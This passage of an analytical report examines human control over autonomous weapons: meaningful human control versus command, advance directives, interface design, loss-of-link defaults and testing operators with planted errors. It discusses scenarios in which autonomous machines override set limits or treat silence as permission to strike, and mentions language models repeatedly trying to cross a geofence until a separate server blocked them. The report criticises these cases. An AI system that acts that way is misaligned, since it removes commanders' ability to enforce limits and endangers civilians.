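| Limit on what it can do | A brief recovery when a crash is imminent | Repeated commands that added up | One command per event, with a maximum |
| Pilot's override | Available throughout | Trim switches, but MCAS restarted after five seconds; cutout switches also removed electric trim | The control column can overcome it |
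| What pilots knew | They train with it | Nothing about it in manuals or training | Manuals and training cover it |

Boeing says the redesign will prevent a repeat of what happened on the Lion Air flight. The regulator's most useful requirement was the broader one that safe flight must not depend on how fast the crew carries out an emergency procedure. A person isn't much of a safeguard in a design that is safe only if they react instantly.

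### What carries over to weapons

Several of these lessons apply to supervised weapons. A gun that resumed firing five seconds after a veto would repeat the worst feature of MCAS, so a veto should last until a person gives a new order. Tests of whether operators can stop a weapon should include the false alarms and conflicting data that would accompany a real fault. A weapon that suppresses or delays an action needs to alert its operator immediately, while there may still be time to act.

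Auto GCAS offers only limited support for weapons that fire themselves, because its mistaken activations usually cause an unwanted climb, whereas a gun that fires by mistake can kill someone. Its closest counterpart in a weapon would be software that blocks a shot, for instance when the target's position matches that of a friendly aircraft. Such software could still be dangerous, because wrongly blocking a shot at a real missile may lose the ship.

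Waymo's statistics apply least to weapons. They rest on millions of comparable trips, a known mileage, a legal duty to report crashes and a human benchmark for the same streets. A weapon would need similar evidence. To be 95% confident that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without an error. The 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran would be more than enough only if someone had established what each strike hit. After many strikes nobody can reach the site, and the attacker may record a dead civilian as a fighter.

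Even a weapon's perfect record could go out of date within weeks. Unlike the pedestrians a Waymo encounters, soldiers try to deceive sensors by building dummy tanks, hiding real ones under nets and jamming navigation signals. Once they learn what a weapon's software looks for, its past error rate is a poor guide to the next engagement.

Stopping is also less often safe in war. A Waymo that can't interpret a junction can usually wait, even if it holds up traffic, but a ship under missile attack can't, and a drone that hovers while waiting for instructions may be shot down. A sentry gun, however, can hold its fire and leave the decision to the soldiers behind it.

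## When does human control count as meaningful, and is command enough?

Uber's test car killed a pedestrian while an operator sat at the wheel, and Auto GCAS can save an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious. A person's presence therefore doesn't guarantee control, and a machine can sometimes do what people want without their taking part at that moment. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have tried to work out how much control is enough, which they call "meaningful human control". Some military researchers reply that armed forces should aim for "meaningful human command" instead.

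### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a minister promised in the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the law's requirements. The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little, for instance that somebody launched the aircraft.

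In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group of that name asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks. It listed three minimum requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
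- *Action.* An operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The phrase "individual attacks" matters because, on this view, control stops being meaningful once a machine goes on to further attacks that each need fresh thought, though one attack can include several targets. The group added that setting a mission's parameters beforehand is "clearly not sufficient human control".

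Other people soon took up the phrase without those two words. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that it had become unclear whether speakers meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A soldier who can switch off a sentry gun has some control over the system, but may have none over any particular shot.

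Article 36 (2016) later expanded its list to four elements in a paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings. People should judge and act in good time, with some possibility of intervening later. Those who build and maintain the system should be accountable, as well as the commander.

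Moyes based this on the law of war, whose rules on attacks address the people who plan or decide on them. A machine carries out a process without applying those rules, so a commander has to judge beforehand whether the likely result is lawful. If the machine moves by itself from one attack to the next, nobody has made that judgement about the second. Moyes feared that armed forces would avoid this requirement by defining "an attack" too broadly. If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack, a single approval could cover all of them, including some that would be unlawful on their own.

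Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. They identified three components of meaningful control: operators make informed, conscious decisions, they know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and testing and training make effective control possible. In an article for Just Security, they argued that a definition which rules out weapons in uncontroversial use for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. This is a useful check on definitions that are too strict, but long use doesn't prove that people have had a weapon under control. Many countries have automatic modes in their air defences, as Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, but Patriot's record in 2003 was controversial.

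Critics often complain that "meaningful" is too vague to apply. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports such a standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agreed on the elements. The adjective only indicates that some kinds of control aren't enough.

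That was a fair reply in 2016, and researchers have since done much of the refining. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, urge lawyers and ethicists to stop arguing over what an autonomous weapon is and to specify what control should involve. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, merged earlier proposals into five parts: awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. The proposed lists of requirements now overlap heavily, but they still don't settle how much awareness is enough or how reliable a prediction has to be. It is therefore much easier to use the standard to rule out the worst cases than to decide close ones.

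Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, objects to the original elements. She argues that the law already requires commanders to gather information, that requiring a positive act for every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the event, so it doesn't affect what the weapon does. The last objection is incomplete, because people who expect to answer for a result may prepare for it differently. In Mosier's flight simulator study, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often.

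### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of control, and it doesn't require anyone to press a button. The paper starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that theory, someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia still moves their own body but doesn't guide it in the way responsibility requires. The paper adapts the theory to machines and sets two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

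The first condition is *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it would detect whether children were at the target and change its behaviour accordingly. Good test results don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

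The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink.

The same person must understand both a weapon's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the weapon's programmers know exactly where it fails but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that role but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone is conscientious, but nobody has both kinds of understanding, which creates what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

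People can meet both conditions hours before an attack and far away from it, because the conditions concern what people understand and what the system responds to. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a "near-time decision" by an operator for each attack. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control needn't be close in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule can make generals responsible for the judgements they would have to make without making them able to judge, for example, whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

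Designers can also meet the tracking condition by changing the system's surroundings. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under control in a lane closed to them. The sentry gun's crude recognition of people was tolerable in the Korean Demilitarized Zone for the same reason.

On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. The account treats control and lawfulness as separate questions. The weapon did what the commander wanted, so the commander can't blame it for the crime.

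Wood (2026) thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. In Wood's example, a thermostat learns to keep an office at the temperature its owner likes. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague who gets ill in cold rooms is visiting. The thermostat failed to respond to the owner's moral reason for keeping the room warm, but it was still under the owner's control, and the owner had forgotten to change it. This argument works for an office with one expected visitor, but it is less convincing for a weapon operating over a large area, where nobody could have listed beforehand everyone who might turn up.

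Wood's broader argument is more persuasive. Some definitions of meaningful control require a person to oversee the machine while it acts, and so amount to "bans in disguise" on autonomous weapons. Wood argues that limits on where, when and against what a weapon may act can make it an extension of its user's will, even if nobody can reach it after launch. With a "will-offloading" system, by contrast, the user hands over the decision itself. The distinction assumes that users act in good faith. It also contradicts Article 36's view that setting parameters isn't enough.

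### The case for command

Hepworth and colleagues want to drop the demand for control. They take meaningful control to mean that an operator directly supervises a system and can intervene. In war, they argue, such supervision needs a constant link that an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to its operator's speed. They find it "paradoxical" to buy autonomous machines and then restrict their autonomy so that someone can supervise them. Armies also hold people responsible through command, without expecting a general to steer each platoon.

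Meaningful human command extends mission command to machines. The commander sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk. The machine works out how to achieve the result within those bounds, and may divide the task among other machines. The people in the unit remain accountable for what happens.

This argument is strong against anyone who wants an operator with a veto over every action. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because a machine acting alone can meet their two conditions. Hepworth and colleagues also list "Communication, communication, and communication" among the requirements for command. This is awkward because the loss of communication is one of their main reasons for preferring command. They could answer that command needs communication only before the mission and occasionally during it, whereas supervision needs it throughout.

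Hepworth and colleagues took their four "yes and no" verdicts on how far machines fit mission command from a 2020 analysis by Bunker. By the end of the chapter, they have changed all four to "yes".

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What they expect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Only to earn the commander's confidence |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | A working model of the mission, its aims and its limits |
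| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Plans that stay within the aims and limits |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | A method for reaching the result in the order |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | Solutions to problems nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Estimates of risk, and action within a threshold |

The new verdicts are based on a fictional scenario, and writers can make a fictional machine understand whatever the story needs. The scenario shows what a "yes" would look like, but it isn't evidence that any machine qualifies for one. Hepworth and colleagues themselves observe that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has yet defined what it would mean for the machine.

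### An evacuation that broke its limit

In the scenario, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle and tells it the mission's purpose aloud. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one off the road, and a slow one that hides it almost completely. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If it becomes more exposed than expected, it must report at once. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

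The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within the limit, and the commander agrees. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. It sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour immediately. The commander hears of this partway through the detour and replies, "Detour approved". The soldier reaches the surgeons.

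Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly, and a human driver might well have done the same. But the approval came after the vehicle had acted. The order also didn't specify what to do if the commander couldn't be reached, which left that choice to the vehicle. It treated the 5% limit as one it could relax to serve the larger purpose.

That is a good choice for an ambulance, since waiting beside a fallen tree could kill the patient. A weapon with the same freedom would be much more dangerous. Suppose an armed drone must get its commander's approval before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house. If it loses its link and attacks anyway to serve the mission's purpose, the limit has failed when the commander had no other way to enforce it. A commander could prevent this by stating which limits the machine may relax and which it must keep even if the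 mission fails.

Human subordinates need fewer such instructions because they share much more with their commander than the order. A lieutenant sent to destroy trucks doesn't need to be told that a school bus is not a target. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a commander can have well-founded confidence in a machine without any shared beliefs, as long as testing has shown how it behaves within set bounds. This is reasonable when the mission resembles the tests. When it doesn't, behaviour that looks like understanding can have another cause. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to familiar data when it picks which beacon to follow. The soldiers think the vehicle has grown attached to the sergeant.

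### Authorising in advance

Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist whose chapter has the same main title as theirs. Devitt is concerned that people can't pay proper attention to machines that act much faster or slower than human thought. Software that counters a cyberattack may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. An undersea vehicle may cross empty ocean for so long that its operators stop watching. A swarm is similarly hard to follow because it does too much at once.

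Devitt proposes that commanders, lawyers and technical experts think a mission through beforehand by running it in simulation, slowing down the fast decisions and speeding up the slow ones until people can judge them. They would then record what they authorise in an *advance control directive*. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide.

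The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can handle and the missions it may perform. It would also cover the applicable law, the commander's goals and acceptable risks, who is responsible for each function, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep. During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and choose among the permitted actions. When contact returned, it would send the commander a record of what it had done. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo with orders to disable a ship. Devitt argues that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but doesn't argue that these weapons are justified.

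The two proposals share a name but differ over how much freedom a machine should have. Hepworth and colleagues want orders that leave the method open, and they approve when the vehicle exceeds its limit. Devitt expects directives to be more detailed than orders to people, and sees the machine's inability to depart from them as an advantage. Devitt also acknowledges the danger of too much detail, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. Devitt's approach is usually better for a weapon, because a drone that meets something its directive doesn't cover can normally refrain from attacking, and holding back generally does less harm than an improvised strike.

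The medical comparison also provides the best evidence against the idea. Devitt concedes that, according to much research, advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions whose consequences they can foresee. That may work for the torpedo, but it is harder for any weapon that operates among people.

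The comparison is also weak because a relative or doctor at the bedside can decide how the directive applies to the patient, but nobody can do this for a drone out of contact. Patients also consent to risks to themselves, whereas a commander signs off on risks to others. Devitt points out that commanders face legal blame and lasting guilt, which may make them careful, but the civilians in the area face the larger risk without having consented to it.

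One lesson from medical directives carries over well to military command. Courts give more weight to a directive from a patient who had long, informed discussions with medical experts than to one that followed a single conversation. By the same reasoning, a commander's authorisation counts for little if it consists of ticking boxes on a form that a manufacturer filled in.

### Three test cases

The table applies the standards to three uses of force. In the first, an officer looks at a target for two seconds and presses a button. In the second, a crew carefully sets up a missile defence battery and leaves it on automatic overnight. In the third, a commander sends a drone to spend a day searching an area for enemy vehicles, and civilians may arrive in that time.

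| | Two-second approval | Battery on automatic | Day-long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's elements | Fails | Fails the 2013 list, could pass the 2016 one | Fails |
| Tracking and tracing | Fails unless the system would pass without the officer | Can pass | Fails unless it reliably recognises civilians |
| Meaningful human command | Depends on earlier orders | Passes | Can pass |
| Advance control directive | Depends on earlier preparation | Passes | Passes only with much tighter limits |

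The officer who approves in two seconds performs a positive act and will answer for it, but doesn't know enough to be in control. Article 36 had this case in mind when it said that pressing a button without "cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control. The time is only a clue to what the officer knows, since someone who has watched a building for an hour can give the final order in two seconds and still be in control.

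If the officer knows nothing else about the target, any real command comes from earlier decisions. If a commander chose what kinds of building to attack, tested the software on them and set a limit on civilian harm, that commander may be in command, and the officer's button press adds very little. If nobody did those things, nobody is in command, though the button makes it look as if someone is. The command standard is an improvement here because it requires investigators to look at the decisions that determined the target.

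The battery's crew has chosen its sector and hours, checked civilian flight paths and confirmed that the equipment for identifying friendly forces works. Nobody will approve each shot. To satisfy Article 36's 2013 list, the crew would have to treat switching the battery on as the start of one long attack, which is the kind of stretching Moyes warned about. The 2016 elements are easier to satisfy because the area is small, the time is short and somebody can intervene.

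"With care" has to include both tracking and tracing. Patriot's software failed at tracking when it mistook the British Tornado for a missile. If Scharre's account of the F/A-18 is right, tracing was also in doubt, because the officer who ordered the launchers readied didn't realise what the order would do. A battery could meet both conditions one night and not the next without looking any different from outside. In this case, supporters of control and supporters of command largely agree about what the crew should do, even if they use different terms for it.

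They disagree most over the drone. Its commander may have given a clear intent, strict limits and a careful estimate of the risk, all based on the area as it was at dawn. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, control always declines as the area grows and time passes, because people and objects come and go. The commander's aims may also change, such as when the two sides agree to a ceasefire at noon.

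This calculation shows how quickly an authorisation can become outdated. Suppose groups of civilians enter an empty area of 100 square kilometres at random, once every 12 hours on average, and a quarter of the area would receive a quarter of the arrivals. The table gives the chance that nobody has arrived yet.

| Time since the last check | 25 square kilometres | 100 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
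| 1 hour | 98% | 92% |
| 6 hours | 88% | 61% |
| 24 hours | 61% | 14% |

If civilians arrive, the drone won't necessarily attack them, because its software may recognise them. But after the drone has spent a day in the larger area, the commander's belief that the area is empty is probably false, and the civilians' safety depends on the software alone.

An authorisation could therefore expire. The drone might have permission to attack for an hour after somebody last checked the area, and then only watch until a person renewed the permission. This would help keep Devitt's directive from becoming outdated, and it would meet much of Article 36's demand for timely judgement. It has a real military drawback, because jamming would prevent renewal, and armies often send such drones because of jamming. An army that doesn't accept this limit is relying on software to judge whether civilians have arrived.

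### When command is only a new name

Critics can fairly suspect that the word "command" makes a loss of control sound like a military tradition. A commander who can't see, correct or stop a machine could still claim to command it by stating an intent and accepting the blame. Supporters can reply that officers have always sent out patrols they couldn't reach, but the members of a patrol can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can try them for what they do. A machine can't be held responsible, so all the responsibility has to fall on people.

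Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit and its system of controls, and argue that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a machine's use. But each person in that chain may have understood only one part. Tracing usefully adds to their standard by requiring at least one person who understood both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

Another way to detect relabelling is to ask whether a different order would have produced a different result. For example, a commander's order to stay away from a village constrains the drone if it would obey even with its link down, but is closer to advice if the drone might override the order to complete its mission.

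Trabucco describes a fictional strike that passes this test but kills six noncombatants. A Reaper drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission from its operators to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. Having received no answer, the drone fires with one second left. Trabucco argues that the public would wrongly focus on the operator and overlook both the designers and the planner who had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

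For the drone, as for the evacuation vehicle, silence counted as permission. If designers or planners chose that rule, they had command of the decision that mattered well before the operator saw the request, and they used it badly. They could have chosen the opposite rule, and the drone would not have fired.

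## How can an interface keep a person in command?

The drone in Trabucco's story fired because its designers or planners had let silence count as permission. Every interface contains choices like that one, and designers have proposed remedies for most of the failures these choices cause. Few of the remedies are supported by evidence from weapons, and most of the evidence comes from airports, hospitals and office software.

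### Slowing down a hasty approval

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes the user think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests a weapons interface that accepts an approval only after the user has used other sources to check that no civilians are near the target.

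A confirmation step works better if it requires something that only a person who looked could supply, such as the number of vehicles in the courtyard in the latest image. If it only requires ticking a box labelled "I have checked for civilians", users soon learn to click it without checking. The source they check also has to be independent of the one used to select the target. If an outdated database entry put the Minab school on the target list, checking the same database would have confirmed the mistake, but a recent image might have revealed the school.

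Another forcing step makes users record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because people tend to anchor on advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions from pretrial case files. Adding an algorithm's risk score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

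The evidence for forcing steps is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, reports that forcing steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias.

Deciding first also does little good if the person then defers to the machine. Holbrook's participants judged each image before the robot gave its answer, and most changed theirs when it disagreed. An interface therefore needs a rule for disagreements. It could block the strike until there is new evidence, such as a fresh image or the opinion of an analyst who has seen neither answer.

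These steps take time. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a five-minute check of each would add 28.5 hours of work a day, enough to occupy three to four analysts on eight-hour shifts. Such a check is feasible when the target is a building, but impossible when a missile leaves two seconds to decide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, sensibly proposes that when a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, preset limits should govern the action instead of a queue for approval.

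Forcing steps also annoy people, and those that reduce overreliance most are often the most annoying. Requiring a check only when the software reports low confidence would let its confident mistakes through. It would be safer to require one for every strike near homes, every low-confidence proposal and a random sample of the rest.

### Showing what the software doesn't know

Suppose software labels a truck as a missile launcher. A basic display draws a red box around it. A more informative display shows that the software was right in 41 of 50 similar cases, that the picture is 90 seconds old, that the infrared camera has failed, and that the next most likely label was "mobile crane". The operator can then ask for a new picture and check it for features that distinguish a crane from a launcher. Without such information, an operator's power to intervene is more symbolic than real, as Just Security's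 *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns.

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the software correctly identifies about 80% of the objects it labels with 80% confidence. Testers can check this on a range, but an enemy can make the figure unreliable with decoys, because software trained only on real launchers may assign high confidence to a plywood one. It is easier to report accurately that data is missing or old. A display that gave the age of every reading could have alerted the Gettysburg's crew to old identification returns, as long as the equipment recorded the times correctly.

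The evidence on explanations is more discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for people who check the work of AI agents. A new design that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A display like this could make matters worse in a targeting cell, because a more confident officer is less likely to ask for a second look.

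People under pressure may make little use of a system's explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health professionals assign simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a ward or home. The software advised them, shared the decisions with them, or decided alone using priorities they had given it beforehand. The professionals made little use of the software's explanations during the task, though they said afterwards that the explanations were useful. The researchers suspect this was because of time pressure or too much trust in the software.

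Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but the result fits the finding about effort. An interface should put the quickest evidence to check, such as the latest image, beside the label and keep longer explanations for planning and review. Puscas also warns that explanation dashboards add complexity, which can compromise control.

### Keeping the operator aware

In a simulation of security cameras, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). The European Union limits airport staff to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch, although little is known about how their performance changes over time, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes. Short turns suit baggage inspection because each bag is a separate task, but a drone mission continues from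 one turn to the next, so each new supervisor has to learn what is going on.

A drone station could keep its supervisor active with decisions that affect the mission, such as which area to search next. Having the supervisor keep a log wouldn't ensure attention, as Bainbridge warned.

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, the Netherlands' applied research organisation, asked eight soldiers what they would need to keep control of a robot. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual-reality mission with an unarmed robot dog after an explosion in a block of flats. Some said that not knowing what the robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. But several didn't want control to mean more work, such as approving many of the robot's activities.

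In response, the team added requirements that soldiers be able to see where the robot is and what it is doing, and that the robot limit how much it communicates with them. The trial recorded how soldiers felt about an early design but didn't test whether they could catch the robot's mistakes.

An alert has to leave the operator time to understand the situation as well as react. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to notice an alert, 10 to understand the picture and 5 to decide, and the stop order takes another 2 seconds to work. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres in those 20 seconds, so an alert about a bystander has to come while the drone is at least 600 metres from the target. Uber's operator in Tempe got a fifth of a second. But earlier alerts rely on less certain predictions, so more of them will be false, and operators learn to ignore a system that often gives false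 alerts. If the machine detects a bystander too late for a person to respond, it should break off by itself.

### Limits set before launch

People can also control a machine before the difficult moment arrives. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. A person who decides in advance has time to think but knows less about the circumstances. The researchers recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand while keeping the ability to make late adjustments. In their example, an operator forbids a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians before it takes off.

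Crews already limit when some weapons can fire by themselves. One is Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews let it fire by itself only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify.

The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons has proposed limits on a weapon's tasks, target types, operating time and area. A commander can also cap the number of attacks. These limits aren't equally dependable, because a weapon needs different information to stay within each one.

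| Limit | What the weapon needs | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
| Number of attacks | A counter | Each drone in a swarm counts only its own attacks |
| Area | Its own position | Jamming or false navigation signals |
| Target type | Correct recognition | The software mistakes a bus for a tank |

A limit on target type is the weakest kind, because it relies on the software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. An area limit needs a safety margin. If a drone is allowed to attack inside a square with 2-kilometre sides but could be wrong about its position by 200 metres, it should stay 200 metres inside every edge, which removes 36% of the area.

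A cap on attacks limits the damage without making the weapon more accurate. In the earlier example, a drone's software picked out 18 soldiers and 20 civilians. If the drone attacked two of them at random, it would hit about one civilian on average, but it could not hit all 20. For a swarm, the commander has to divide the total number of attacks among the drones before launch, because twenty drones with permission for one attack each can make twenty attacks.

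Software can enforce these limits more easily than the other parts of an advance control directive. A separate program should enforce them, so that the software planning the mission can't relax them. Ramos Silva and Burke's server did this when it blocked the language models' 62 attempts to cross a geofence.

### What to do when contact is lost

A drone's only sign that its operator is out of reach is that no signal has arrived for a while, so designers have to choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost. If it waits only one second, every brief fade interrupts the mission, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 900 metres without supervision during a 30-second wait.

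Once the wait is over, the drone needs a default action, and every default has its own danger.

| Default | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the drone and takes the weapon away from the target | Can lead the enemy to the launch site; needs working navigation |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Uses up the battery and makes an easy target |
| Self-neutralise | Prevents a later attack nobody has authorised | Debris or a faulty fuse can hurt people; the enemy may recover the parts |

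The idea of self-neutralising weapons dates back at least to 1907, when a Hague convention required anchored naval mines to become harmless if they broke loose from their moorings. Recovered weapons can also reveal secrets, and much of what Ukraine knows about the V2U comes from wreckage.

No single default suits a whole flight. A drone that loses its link on the way to the target might circle over empty ground for two minutes, then go home, or disarm itself and land if its battery runs low. Three seconds before impact, it can do none of this, and a sudden turn might send it into a building nobody had checked. The commander should therefore choose a default for each phase, including the point after which the attack will go ahead. The TNO soldiers, who expected missions to depart from the plan, similarly wanted the robot to carry instructions for likely "what-if" situations.

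An enemy who knows what drones do by default when they lose contact can exploit it. If jamming always sends them home, the enemy can defend a position without shooting anything down. An army facing this will want to change the default to "continue the attack", which removes the protection when operators can no longer supervise the drones. The interface should at least require a named commander to make that change before launch, and record who made it.

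### Recording what the person saw

The Vincennes's data tapes recorded what the sensors measured, but Fogarty's investigators had to work out from testimony what people had looked at and heard. A better log would include what was on the screen at each moment, the age of the data, the options the software ranked lower, every button press and spoken order, and the time each command reached the weapon.

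The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of recommended practices from the University of Southern Denmark, compares such logs to an airliner's black box. It suggests that the records could cover events during use or the viewpoints of the people involved, and need not be technical data. It also calls for explainable AI to document the system's reasoning, but Van der Waa and colleagues note that explanations which highlight the factors behind a decision can be unreliable or misleading. Investigators would learn more if the log kept the original inputs and the exact software version, so that they could run the decision again.

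An attack drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes. It can send them to the control station during the flight, but not after it loses contact. Investigators will therefore tend to have the least evidence about attacks made when no operator could intervene. That is another reason to forbid new attacks after the link fails.

### Testing with planted errors

Testers can plant known errors to find out whether an operator would catch a mistake, which approval records can't show. Airports have done this for years. Their software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the item was fake.

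Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Separating better from worse screeners with modest reliability took roughly 100 images per person, and more when most people scored near the top. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend higher reliability, which took 159 to 324 images per person.

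Screeners who did well on planted images were also better at catching undercover testers with real prohibited items. But they found only 79% of the items in 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing people, but they exaggerate how well people will do against real threats. The airport data also didn't include false alarms, so a screener who reported nearly every bag would have scored very well.

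Asking people how well they supervised is a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who check an AI agent's work, separates how careful people think they were from whether they looked for further evidence and whether they found and fixed the defect. Each task contains no defect, an obvious one or a silent one. TNO's proposed measures of control include people's own sense of control, whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness to decide, and whether they later found the team's decisions ethical. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* also mentions a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. These measures are all useful, but only planted errors show directly whether a person stops a wrong action.

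A trial of a drone-control station might have twenty trained operators each supervise four simulated drones for ten two-hour shifts. The software proposes a target every two minutes, or 600 per operator, and testers make 30 of those proposals wrong. Some errors are obvious, such as a bus labelled as a tank, while others are hard to notice, such as a correct label on an hour-old picture. Half the operators, chosen at random, have an ordinary approval button, and the other half have to record their own judgement and consult another source before approving a target.

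The testers also add events that the operator can't handle just by approving or refusing proposals. Once a shift, an ambulance that the software has failed to label drives into the area. Twice a shift, the operator hears by radio that civilians are near a target he or she has already approved. At some point the commander closes part of the area to attack. This last event tests command as well as vigilance, because it shows whether changing the order changes the effect.

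| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong proposals refused, out of 30 | Little better than refusing at random |
| Sound actions stopped | Correct proposals refused, out of 570 | So many that a unit would drop the checks |
| Stop orders in time | Time from the radio message until the drone breaks off | Any strike that a prompt stop could have prevented |
| Changed orders obeyed | Attacks in the closed area after the commander's order | Any attack |
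| Confidence | Operators' own ratings after each shift | Ratings rise but the catch rate doesn't |

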